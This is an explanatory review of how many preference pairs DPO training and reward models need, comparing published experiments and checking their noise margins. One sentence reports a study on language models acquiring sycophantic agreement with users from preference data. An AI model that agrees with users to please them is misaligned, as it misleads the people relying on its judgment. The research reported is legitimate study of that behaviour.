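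Even the best of these results could easily be noise. The supervised model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 across sampling seeds, the same size as the largest gain. The development set had only twelve sonnets, and the reported gains come from the best of up to eight passes. Making the pairs also meant holding back half of the sonnets from supervised training. The model trained on all of the sonnets scored 41.75 before DPO, while the model trained on half of them scored 41.46 before DPO and 41.74 after it, so the 65 pairs only made up for the missing supervised examples.

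More pairs would not necessarily have helped. Feng and Yang had 283,011 pairs for another task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and DPO raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05% in a single run. Each pair contrasted the correct label with the incorrect one, so the pairs added almost no information to the supervised examples.

A few hundred pairs can still change a larger model's behaviour noticeably, though the change may not be an improvement. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes an entry in a competition to detect polarising text. After DPO on 330 pairs, the model missed 132 polarising texts and wrongly flagged 155 others. The team then tried all 721 candidate pairs, including the duplicates and the pairs with mismatched lengths that it had filtered out. Training on the larger dataset made the model more likely to flag a text but no better at telling which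 texts were polarising. The model missed only 64 polarising texts but wrongly flagged 274 others, and its overall F1 score, which balances the two kinds of error, fell from 0.789 to 0.764.

OpenAI's developer guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) contains a more successful example, which tunes GPT-4.1 mini to answer customers in the cheerful voice of a fictional company. The code generates 500 pairs, each with an enthusiastic reply marked as better than a curt one, and trains on 400 of them. A judge rated the original model's replies an average of 2.525 out of 4 for friendliness and energy, and DPO raised that average by 0.45.

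The test had only 50 prompts, but a shift of this size is probably larger than the margin of error. If the change in rating had a standard deviation of one point across prompts, the 95% margin would be about 0.28. However, 49 of the 50 test prompts are variations on one question about faster shipping, because the code expands ten seed questions into 500 without shuffling them. The example therefore shows that 400 pairs can teach a customer-service tone, but not how far that tone carries over to other conversations.

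### One thousand to six thousand pairs

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 preference pairs to improve a model that was already strong at mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's reasoning model Nemotron. For each of 16,500 mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter model generated the better response and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family generated the worse one. A judge rated every solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as whether each step followed from the one before. The team then trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gap on one of these qualities.

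All of the 1,000-pair sets helped. The best raised accuracy by 2 points on easier mathematics tests, 2.3 points on harder ones and 0.8 points on questions from science and other subjects. Training on all 16,500 pairs raised the average score on the four harder tests from 56.4% to 60%, a gain of about 3.6 points, so the best 1,000 pairs achieved nearly two-thirds of the full dataset's gain on those tests. The 5,000-pair sets all came within 0.65 points of the full dataset, and some beat it.

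The tests can barely resolve differences this small. Two of the four harder tests are AIME competitions with 30 problems each. If the model goes from never solving one AIME problem to always solving it, the four-test average rises by 0.8 points, which is more than any gap between 5,000 pairs and the full dataset. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each AIME problem, but that only reduces the noise from sampling the model's answers, not the noise from having so few problems. The gain is more persuasive because it appeared whichever quality they used to select the pairs, although some of the selections overlapped heavily. At 1,000 pairs, the sets for two of the qualities shared 87% of their pairs.

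Selecting the 1,000 pairs required building all 16,500 first. The team generated 33,000 solutions and had the judge rate each one five times before ranking the pairs. Selection therefore reduced the amount of training but not the amount of data collection, and 1,000 random pairs might have produced a smaller gain.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes gains of one or two points hard to interpret. They trained on pairs from 3,500 problems, with both solutions written by the same model. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the average over seven mathematics tests from 71.1% to 73.0%. When they reversed the labels, so that the incorrect solution counted as better, the score still rose by at least 0.8 points. The team suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain could also come from choosing the best-performing checkpoint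 of each run, which would raise the scores whatever the labels were.

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tests random subsets, which *Decomposing the Delta* does not. The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3 8B on 6,000 random pairs and on the full datasets, which are about ten times as large. One version had only basic supervised fine-tuning, and the other was Meta's finished Instruct model. One dataset was UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a variety of other models. The other used the same prompts with responses from Llama 3 Instruct, so it was on-policy for that model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer responses.

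| Starting model | Who wrote the responses | Before DPO | 6,000 random pairs | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | Other models | 9.6% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Basic fine-tuning | Llama 3 Instruct | 9.6% | 11.6% | 19.9% |
| Instruct | Other models | 22.9% | 22.7% | 28.6% |
| Instruct | Llama 3 Instruct | 22.9% | 31.5% | 32.3% |

In the two Instruct rows, the number of pairs needed depended heavily on which model wrote the responses. With its own responses, the model gained 8.6 points from 6,000 pairs, well beyond the margin of error, and only 0.8 more from the rest of the dataset. With other models' responses, it gained nothing from 6,000 pairs and nearly 6 points from the full dataset. The version with basic fine-tuning gained 2.7 and 2.0 points from 6,000 pairs, which is within the margin of error of about 3 points at such low win rates. Its gains from the full datasets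 clearly exceed that margin.

Deng and colleagues also tried 2,000 random pairs on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, and whether the full dataset worked better depended on the task. With UltraFeedback, the model beat an old OpenAI model on 83% of prompts after 2,000 pairs and 81% after the full dataset, a difference within the error. On a set of helpful and harmless dialogues from Anthropic, 2,000 pairs did worse than the full dataset, at 84% against 92%. On summaries of Reddit posts, they did better, at 47% against 37%. Both of these gaps are larger than the error for 400 test prompts. There are no scores for the starting model, so we can't tell how much it gained from either amount of data.

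### An early learning curve

Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, measured how a model improved as the number of pairs grew into the tens of thousands. They combined three public datasets into a training set of 67,248 pairs and drew random subsets of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. They trained OpenHermes 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on each subset with three random seeds, then did the same for each dataset separately, which produced 60 models in all. A judge compared each one with the starting model on MT-Bench, and the score was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

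| Dataset | Training pairs | Best gain at any size | Average gain over the five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Questions and answers | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

Bernardelle and Demartini conclude that more data generally helps, that combining datasets helps further, and that conversational data is especially effective for its size. Performance dropped markedly at 60% of the combined data and then recovered, which they take as a sign that the choice of pairs matters.

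How much of this exceeds the noise depends on details of MT-Bench. For one model and 80 questions with no ties, the margin of error on wins minus losses is 22 points. If two-fifths of the comparisons are ties, it falls to about 17. Each question also has a follow-up, and if the judge's verdicts on the two parts were fully independent, the margin would fall further, to 12. Averaging over three seeds could reduce it to 7, but only if none of the noise came from the choice of questions. The true margin is probably between 7 and 22 points.

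The combined dataset very likely improved the model. Its average gain of 15.4 points comes from 15 separately trained models, although all of them answered the same questions. The gains from the separate datasets are much less certain. The best results, between 7.5 and 8.5 points, exceed the margin only under the most favourable assumptions, and each is the highest of five scores, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The differences between the three datasets are well within the error, so the study offers little evidence that conversations are better than questions and answers.

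The dip at 60% could also be noise. Bernardelle and Demartini point out that two of the three runs followed similar paths (correlation 0.94, p = 0.006). That p-value fits six points rather than five, so the calculation probably includes the model before training, whose gain is zero in every run by definition. The runs also shared their test questions, which would make their scores move together. The third run followed a different path between 40% and 80%.

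The combined dataset's advantage is hard to attribute to its size. UltraFeedback supplies three-quarters of the combined pairs, yet the combination gained twice as much on average as UltraFeedback alone. Bernardelle and Demartini plausibly attribute the advantage to greater variety, but 80 questions are too few to confirm a difference of 8 points in wins minus losses.

A newer experiment with a similar range of sizes found that the win rate did not rise with the number of pairs. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) studies an iterative method in which the model writes new responses in each of three rounds. Varying the number of responses per prompt changed the number of selected pairs from 6,733 to 68,819, but the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. The researchers note that the larger sets also led to more weight updates and that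 the variety of the pairs may have changed. Even so, ten times as many pairs made no difference that a test of AlpacaEval's size could detect.

### The same pairs on different starting models

Whether preference pairs help at all can depend on the starting model. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) tracked the scores of Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version during training on BeaverTails, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and safety. To save memory, the researchers used LoRA and QLoRA, which train only a small set of added weights. Each run used 11,200 samples (700 steps of 16), and they repeated every experiment with five seeds.

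DPO steadily improved the instruction-tuned model's ability to follow instructions but harmed that of the model that had only been pretrained. After DPO on the helpfulness pairs, the instruction-tuned model won 15.3% of AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, and the pretrained model won 3.6%. After supervised training on the better responses alone, the instruction-tuned model won 8.1% and the pretrained model 7.1%. DPO uses the model's own probabilities as the reward, and the researchers suggest that a pretrained model's probabilities are a poor measure of response quality.

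The study is less useful for finding a minimum. Its curves plot performance relative to the level after 1,600 samples, so they start too late to show whether a few hundred would have been enough. Each point is also a checkpoint from a longer run, so later points reflect more updates as well as more data.

### Is a few thousand pairs a floor?

Practitioners often treat a few thousand pairs as the minimum for DPO and tens of thousands as normal. OpenAI's guide recommends "thousands to tens of thousands", though its example uses 400. AWS's documentation for tuning Amazon's Nova models, *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, recommends at least 1,000 pairs. *DPO Quick Start*, from the fine-tuning tools company OpenPipe, sets a minimum of 500 rows. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* suggests at least 100 to 500 examples, but it refers readers to advice on supervised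 tuning, so the number may not have been chosen with pairs in mind. AWS and Google give no experiments to support their numbers.

Narrow behaviours can need fewer than a few thousand pairs. All 400 training pairs in OpenAI's example contrast an enthusiastic reply with a curt one, so every update pushes the model in much the same direction. The test also measures only the quality the pairs train. In a general dataset, one pair may differ in accuracy, another in completeness and a third in format, so each quality appears in only part of the data, and some labels are wrong. The 805 prompts in a general test such as AlpacaEval also cover many kinds of request.

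The BeaverTails experiments show a similar contrast within a single model. DPO on the safety pairs raised the instruction-tuned model's score on a toxicity test from 1.27 to 3.52, where higher means less toxic. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed, from 53.5% to 52.9%. The researchers think safety is easier to learn because it is a more objective preference than helpfulness.

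For general assistant quality, a minimum of a few thousand pairs is plausible but unproven. The clearest gain from a random subset needed 6,000 on-policy pairs, and none of these studies tested whether 600 would have produced part of it. AlpacaEval would usually miss a true 2-point gain from a smaller dataset, and MT-Bench would almost always miss it, so the apparent minimum may be partly due to the small size of the tests. The second half of the rule describes common practice, since Zephyr and Tülu 3 both used at least tens of thousands of pairs, but the results from 5,000 and 6,000 pairs show that this many are not always necessary.

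Some specific behaviours take many pairs to learn. A model can pick up a habit of agreeing with users from preference data that wasn't written to teach it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that this habit needed at least 75,000 randomly chosen pairs to become as strong as it did with the full dataset.

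## When do further pairs stop helping, and which pairs are worth adding?

The dataset size at which more preference pairs stop helping varies. In the Tülu 3 experiments, adding pairs with new prompts kept improving the model, but adding pairs that reused old prompts did not. In Olmo 3, some scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then fell, while another was still rising. The size varies partly because a larger dataset usually means a longer training run, and DPO has no natural stopping point.

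### New prompts and repeated prompts

Lambert and colleagues tried two ways of enlarging a preference dataset. In the first, every added pair had its own prompt, and the trained model improved noticeably on several benchmarks as the dataset grew. In the second, they made more pairs from the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each prompt has four existing responses, enough for six pairs, and they expanded the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000. On average, the model trained on the largest dataset did about as well as the one trained on the smallest. Scores on GSM8K, AlpacaEval and DROP, a reading test, fell slightly as the number of pairs per prompt increased.

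Adding pairs on old prompts and adding new prompts both increase the number of weight updates if the number of passes stays the same. Six times as many pairs on old prompts brought no gain, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gain from new prompts. The extra pairs also overlap heavily, as InstructGPT's did.

Whether the model has already seen a prompt in supervised training matters less. The team compared 100,000 prompts from the supervised data with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts worked slightly better, and combining both worked best. About half of the 8B model's final pairs reuse prompts from its supervised training.

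New prompts do not always help, either. One candidate mixture for the 8B model averaged 62.27 across the team's benchmarks. With added pairs that used new prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the average was 61.55. The difference may be noise, but the team had no evidence that the added pairs helped. They left 82,783 such pairs out of the 8B model's data but kept them for the 70B model.

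### Different tasks peak at different sizes

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues varied the number of delta-learning pairs, in which a large model's response counts as better than a small model's. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, adding pairs either didn't help or lowered the scores. The score on the 2024 AIME had not levelled off when the other two began to drop, so any dataset size favoured some tasks over others.

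This is why the team tuned dataset size together with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Olmo 3's preference training makes only one pass over the data, so using fewer pairs also stops training earlier. The decline after 100,000 pairs shows that a run can be too long, but the later pairs were not necessarily bad. A run with 200,000 pairs and a lower learning rate might have avoided it.

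The peak is also specific to one kind of pair and one training setup. The Tülu 3 team trained its 8B model on nearly three times as many pairs, but it drew them from a varied set of models and chose its own learning rate.

### Why more pairs mean more optimisation

DPO's tendency to go too far follows from its gradient. Write $m = \beta[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ for the margin by which the policy ranks a pair correctly. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

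$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero (it is still 0.018 at a margin of 4), so training on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly still pushes the margin wider. This includes pairs the policy has never seen. If every pair contrasts responses from the same large model and the same small one, the policy may rank most of the second 100,000 pairs correctly before training on them, and each one still pushes it further in the same direction.

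Conflicting labels would limit how far the margin widens. If 80% of the labels for some kind of contrast favour one side and 20% favour the other, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, and rises if the margin widens further. If all the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, so the margin can grow indefinitely.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which policy would minimise the loss completely. If $\pi_w$ is the distribution of the better responses and $\pi_l$ that of the worse ones, and the two responses in a pair are independent draws, the result is

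$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so a response that is twice as likely to appear on the better side as on the worse side would have its probability multiplied by about 1,000 before normalisation. Real runs stop far short of this policy, and how close they get depends on the learning rate and the number of updates. With 128 pairs per update, one pass over 100,000 pairs takes about 780 updates, and one pass over 200,000 takes about 1,560.

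*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case of overshooting. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs whose better response had three headings and whose worse response had two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. Supervised training on the three-heading responses instead reduced the average to 4.4. When both responses in a pair had three headings, DPO left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. The three-versus-two pairs had taught the model that more headings were better, without setting an upper limit.

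### How large a gap between the responses?

The heading experiment was a small test of a broader claim, the delta learning hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a pair can improve a model as long as one response is better than the other, even if neither is better than what the model can already write.

Geng and colleagues tested the idea at scale on the 8B Tülu 3 model after supervised training. They reused about 265,000 of Tülu 3's preference prompts, with Qwen 2.5 3B supplying the better response in each pair and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the worse. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's original pairs, which used stronger responses and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised it to 63.0. Pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B raised the model's GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama 3.2 3B itself scored only 75.7.

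The researchers then built 21 datasets, one from each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The gain from DPO increased with the average difference in rating up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that 5,000 pairs selected for a large rating gap performed nearly as well as their full dataset.

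Olmo 3's developers had the opposite problem, a lack of contrast. They first updated the Tülu 3 pipeline with a better judge and more capable response models, but the new pairs gave an average of 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from their older data. Most of the response models were now so good that the two responses in a pair hardly differed. Including responses from weaker models for every prompt raised the average to 56.3, and always using the lowest-rated response as the worse one raised it to 57.4.

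A quality gap between two responses does not always make the pair useful. In the Qwen experiments, training the 8B student on pairs of responses from the 72B model and either the 32B or the 14B model made it worse. Both responses in these pairs were far better than the student's own, and training lowered the probability of both. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour. The same pair might help a stronger model, so a pair's difficulty depends on the model being trained.

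The researchers also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose behaviour depends on the direction of a single vector. Let $\theta_0$ be the student, $\theta_c$ the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the line

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda\left(\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}\right)$$

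where $\lambda$ grows with the learning rate and the number of steps. The difference between the teachers points partly toward the correct classifier and partly toward the teachers' own errors. With many dimensions, those errors usually have little to do with the student's, so a short move along the line helps. A long one builds up the errors.

For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, with unrelated errors and vectors of equal length, this formula gives a peak accuracy of about 80.2%. Accuracy returns to 80% at roughly twice the distance of the peak and eventually falls to 57%, below both teachers. Every step uses fresh pairs, so the decline comes from the amount of training, not from repeating pairs. A language model is far more complicated, but the curve has the same shape as the AlpacaEval curve in Olmo 3.

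### How good does the better response have to be?

The two research teams started from the same 8B Tülu 3 model but reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much the quality of the better response in a pair matters. Geng and colleagues found that once this response is about as good as what the model being tuned would write, improving it further brings quickly diminishing returns. Pan and colleagues concluded that its quality matters more than anything else about the pair.

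Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and used a reward model to rank each set of five from best to worst. They then trained on different combinations of these responses.

| Better response | Worse response | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 | 74.3 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 78.6 | 75.8 |
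| High | Worst | 30.9 | 79.5 | 77.0 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 80.4 | 77.4 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

Raising the quality of the better response in each pair from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval. The worse response stayed the same, so this also widened the quality gap between the two, and the researchers built further datasets to separate the effects. Higher quality added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the better responses were held fixed, well within AlpacaEval's error.

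Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues average 11 tests, including AlpacaEval. A rise of 10.7 points on AlpacaEval alone would raise that average by only about one point. On GSM8K and IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, the better responses made a difference of about one point, too small to distinguish from noise. The AlpacaEval scores in the delta learning experiments also ranged from 15.8 when Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the better responses to 36.1 when the 3B model did.

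The benchmarks do not explain everything, because Pan and colleagues also found that better responses raised MMLU from 61.4 to 64.8 and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 56.1 to 62.2. But their weakest pairs still raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8, just over half the gain from the best pairs. That is hard to explain unless the model learned something from the contrast within each pair.

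A deeper disagreement is about whether the quality of the better responses limits how good the trained model can become. Pan and colleagues argue that it does, and prove that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. Their proof assumes that training can change the probability of each response separately. In a language model all responses share the same weights, so training on one can also affect others. The GSM8K result is evidence against a strict limit, since the student improved to 81.5 by training on responses from a model that scored 75.7. The formula for $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ doesn't imply a strict limit either. If the worse responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the final policy matches the distribution of the better responses, but at the usual smaller values of $\beta$ it goes beyond that distribution.

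Response quality seems to matter more as the student gets stronger. Tülu 3's final mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 points for the 70B model. Lambert and colleagues suggest this is because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models less capable than the 70B one. They also found that regenerating the responses and labels for existing prompts improved results, so an old dataset's prompts can remain useful even when its responses are too weak.

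A small share of on-policy responses can also help. When Pan and colleagues made 10% of a high-quality dataset on-policy by using the student's own outputs as the worse responses, the student's AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. At 20%, the score was 39.2. Making 10% of a low-quality dataset on-policy in the same way added only 1.9 points.

### Pairs from only two models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) that delta learning often works badly when only two models supply the pairs. They started with a dataset of responses from many models, labeled by a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a larger and a smaller model of the same family, and did this for five such pairs of models. They also made a version with responses from nine models, using each model's scores on a few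 benchmarks instead of a judge to decide which response counted as better. Every run made 1,000 updates with 128 pairs each. The table gives the average gain over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Student | Many models, judge | Two models (average of five pairs) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 3.18 | 0.55 | 1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.83 | 0.82 | 2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 2.64 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
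| Mistral 7B | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The contrast was even larger for OLMo 2 1B, the model the original dataset was designed for. It gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks with the judged data and lost 0.14 on average with the two-model data.

The researchers attribute this to shortcuts. Suppose that the larger model uses some formatting feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. Looking only at that feature, and guessing when it doesn't separate the two, a classifier could pick the "better" response with accuracy

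$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r\rvert$$

If 80% of preferred responses and 30% of rejected ones use bullet points, guessing the preferred response from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time, whether the dataset has 10,000 pairs or a million. When a varied set of models writes the responses, the model that uses bullet points most will sometimes write the better response and sometimes the worse, so bullet points become less useful for predicting which response is preferred.

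The training runs fit this explanation. The policy learned to rank two-model pairs correctly about 27% more often than the judged pairs, without a matching gain on benchmarks. In one dataset, a simple classifier could perfectly separate better answers to GSM8K problems from worse ones using formatting alone. The two-model data also needed lower learning rates, because rates that worked for the judged data often caused severe losses, as expected if every pair pushes the policy toward the same irrelevant features, with no conflicting labels to limit the margin.

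Using nine models improved on the two-model average for three of the four students, but by at most 1.2 points, some of which could be noise. The improvement was clearer on IFEval, where Qwen1.5 4B, for example, gained 9.1 points with nine models and nothing with two.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, and the choice of benchmarks explains little of it. Without AlpacaEval, which Curci and colleagues did not use, the Qwen pairs and the original Tülu 3 pairs in the earlier study still each gained about 4.3 points over the other ten tests. Two other differences seem more relevant:

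- Some of the new pairs may have been too strong for their students. OLMo 2 1B Instruct, which wrote worse responses in two of the datasets, scored 67.5% on GSM8K, while the OLMo 2 1B student scored 51.9%. Such pairs resemble the ones from Qwen 72B and 32B that harmed the Tülu student.
- Curci and colleagues discarded responses that ran into the length limit. Geng and colleagues noticed that their small models sometimes repeated the same text until they reached it, so part of their gain may have come from teaching the student to avoid obviously broken answers.

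Neither team tested these explanations. The Olmo 3 experiments suggest that delta learning is most useful as one source among several. Two-model pairs alone averaged 57.6, the improved judged pairs averaged 57.4, and the two together averaged 60.4. More than two-thirds of the improvement over two-model pairs alone came from one reasoning benchmark, BigBenchHard, so the benefit of combining the two may be narrower than the average suggests.

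### Cleaner labels and better mixtures

Another way to choose pairs is to remove those whose labels look wrong. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five public datasets under identical training settings and scored every pair with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, the scores matched the label on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The researchers then built a new mixture, UltraMix, from all five, keeping non-redundant pairs with good prompts, useful kinds of task and labels that matched the scores. UltraMix did better on key benchmarks than the Tülu 3 data, the best of the five, despite being 30% smaller. That makes it about 190,000 pairs if the comparison is with the 271,409-pair version of Tülu 3.

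UltraMix is good evidence that a developer can improve on a large dataset while shrinking it, but weaker evidence that correct labels caused the improvement. Its pairs also differ from Tülu 3's in source, task and prompt quality, and the researchers found that filtering by prompt quality or reward score alone was not enough. The reward model also makes mistakes, so some of the 20 to 30% of labels that conflict with its scores are probably right, and others compare responses that are nearly equal.

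Other experiments found little benefit from cleaner labels. The delta learning data labelled the larger model's response as better in every pair, but GPT-4o's judgments differed in about a fifth of them. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the pairs with GPT-4o's choices, the average score fell from 63.4 to 62.9. Tülu 3's developers generated 66,000 pairs with precise constraints, then filtered them to about 26,000 whose better response passed an automatic check. The filtered set added only one point on IFEval and slightly lowered the overall average, so the team used unchecked pairs in the final mixture.

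Random labelling errors may do little harm because they partly cancel out. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the average gradient at the start of training still points in the right direction and is 60% as strong as with perfect labels. A consistent error, such as always favouring one model's formatting, does not cancel out. This could explain why relabelling a fifth of the pairs hardly mattered in one study, while shortcuts that ran through whole datasets mattered a great deal in another.

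Accurate labels also don't make a dataset broadly useful. Code-Preference-Pairs, the only specialised dataset among the five, had the fewest disputed labels. It raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's score on the programming test HumanEval from 57.9 to 70.7, the largest gain of the five, but lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. The datasets also differed little in prompt difficulty, with most prompts in all five rated medium or hard.

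Adding pairs with prompts about a weak skill does not reliably improve that skill. In the Tülu 3 experiments, special sets of mathematics and coding pairs did not improve the scores they were meant to improve. In the Olmo 3 experiments, a larger share of coding prompts lowered the coding scores. Ettinger and colleagues point out that a prompt about code does not guarantee that the two responses differ in the quality of their code. They chose a mixture by training models on nine candidates and comparing the results with those from a near-random sample of 100,000 pairs, which was already hard to beat.

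## How many comparisons does a reward model need before a policy can be optimised against it?

A reward model needs at least a few thousand comparisons to be worth optimising against, and no published dataset size makes it safe to optimise against one without limit. In the best-known controlled experiment, reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons let a policy improve further before its real quality starts to fall, but each tenfold increase in data adds only a modest gain. Many published figures measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response in pairs it has not seen, which is an easier test than optimising a policy against it.

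### Accuracy on held-out pairs

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 human comparisons for an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. They trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of these and kept the rest for evaluation. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised accuracy by only about 0.4%. At those rates, a reward model would have to be more than 20 times as large to gain as much accuracy as it would from twice as many comparisons.

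Each equal gain in accuracy requires doubling the number of comparisons, so at WebGPT's rate, going from 16,000 to 160,000 would add only about six points. Accuracy also has a limit, because people disagree about which response is better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites an agreement rate of 73% between InstructGPT's labellers. Two labellers would agree about that often if each picked the more popular response 84% of the time, and a reward model that always predicted the popular choice would then match a labeller's choice only 84% of the time.

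The gain per doubling also depends on the dataset. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. Accuracy rose fastest, by 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, on the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and larger models gained less than smaller ones. The models reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10 to 25% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpful and harmless dialogues, but needed at least half of SafeRLHF.

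Reporting accuracy as a share of its final value makes small datasets look better than they are, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If the final accuracy is 70%, a reward model at 95% of that level scores 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its lead over guessing. This measure also understates the effect of label errors in the study, where reward models trained with 30% of the labels flipped kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. If the peak is 70%, a model that keeps 90% of it scores 63% and has lost about a third of its lead. The flipped labels also pushed the models' predictions toward 50%, so they separated good responses from bad ones less sharply.

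On RewardBench, which tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning, training on more data often did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, a reward model trained on 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF scored higher than one trained on 140,000 from HH-RLHF. A developer who tests only on held-out pairs from the training dataset could therefore keep buying labels that raise the score on those pairs but barely improve the reward model elsewhere.

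### Millions of comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) went far beyond these sizes by using forum votes as labels. They took about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as better. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the pairs. Whether more pairs helped depended on what the test measured.

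| Kind of test | What the reward model has to recognise | Effect of more pairs on test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Planted errors, or polished answers that miss the question | Fell steadily for every model size |
| Objective | The correct answer in mathematics, code or factual questions | Fell throughout for 72B, gave mixed results for 7B and did not improve for 1.5B |
| Subjective | The response that people or GPT-4 preferred | Levelled off early or rose |

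The subjective tests, which come closest to what most preference tuning aims at, showed no benefit from scale. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their reward models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while some of the judges still favoured both.

The source of the pairs mattered too. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a 7B reward model scored 84.4 on RewardBench after training on StackExchange, 77.0 on Reddit and 69.0 on Quora. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3, so a narrow set of topics hurt the score much less than a poor source did.

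Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and found that adding pairs helped little unless they had been checked. In an experiment with an early version of the collection, 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not improve the reward model beyond its starting point, while checked pairs kept improving it. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the 16 million in that version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters.

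The checking combined people and language models:

1. People labelled a small set of pairs under detailed guidelines, using search engines and other tools.
2. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in their instructions as examples. The team chose pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes.
3. Reward models from the earlier rounds filtered the remaining millions, and language models relabelled many of the pairs on which they disagreed with the existing label.

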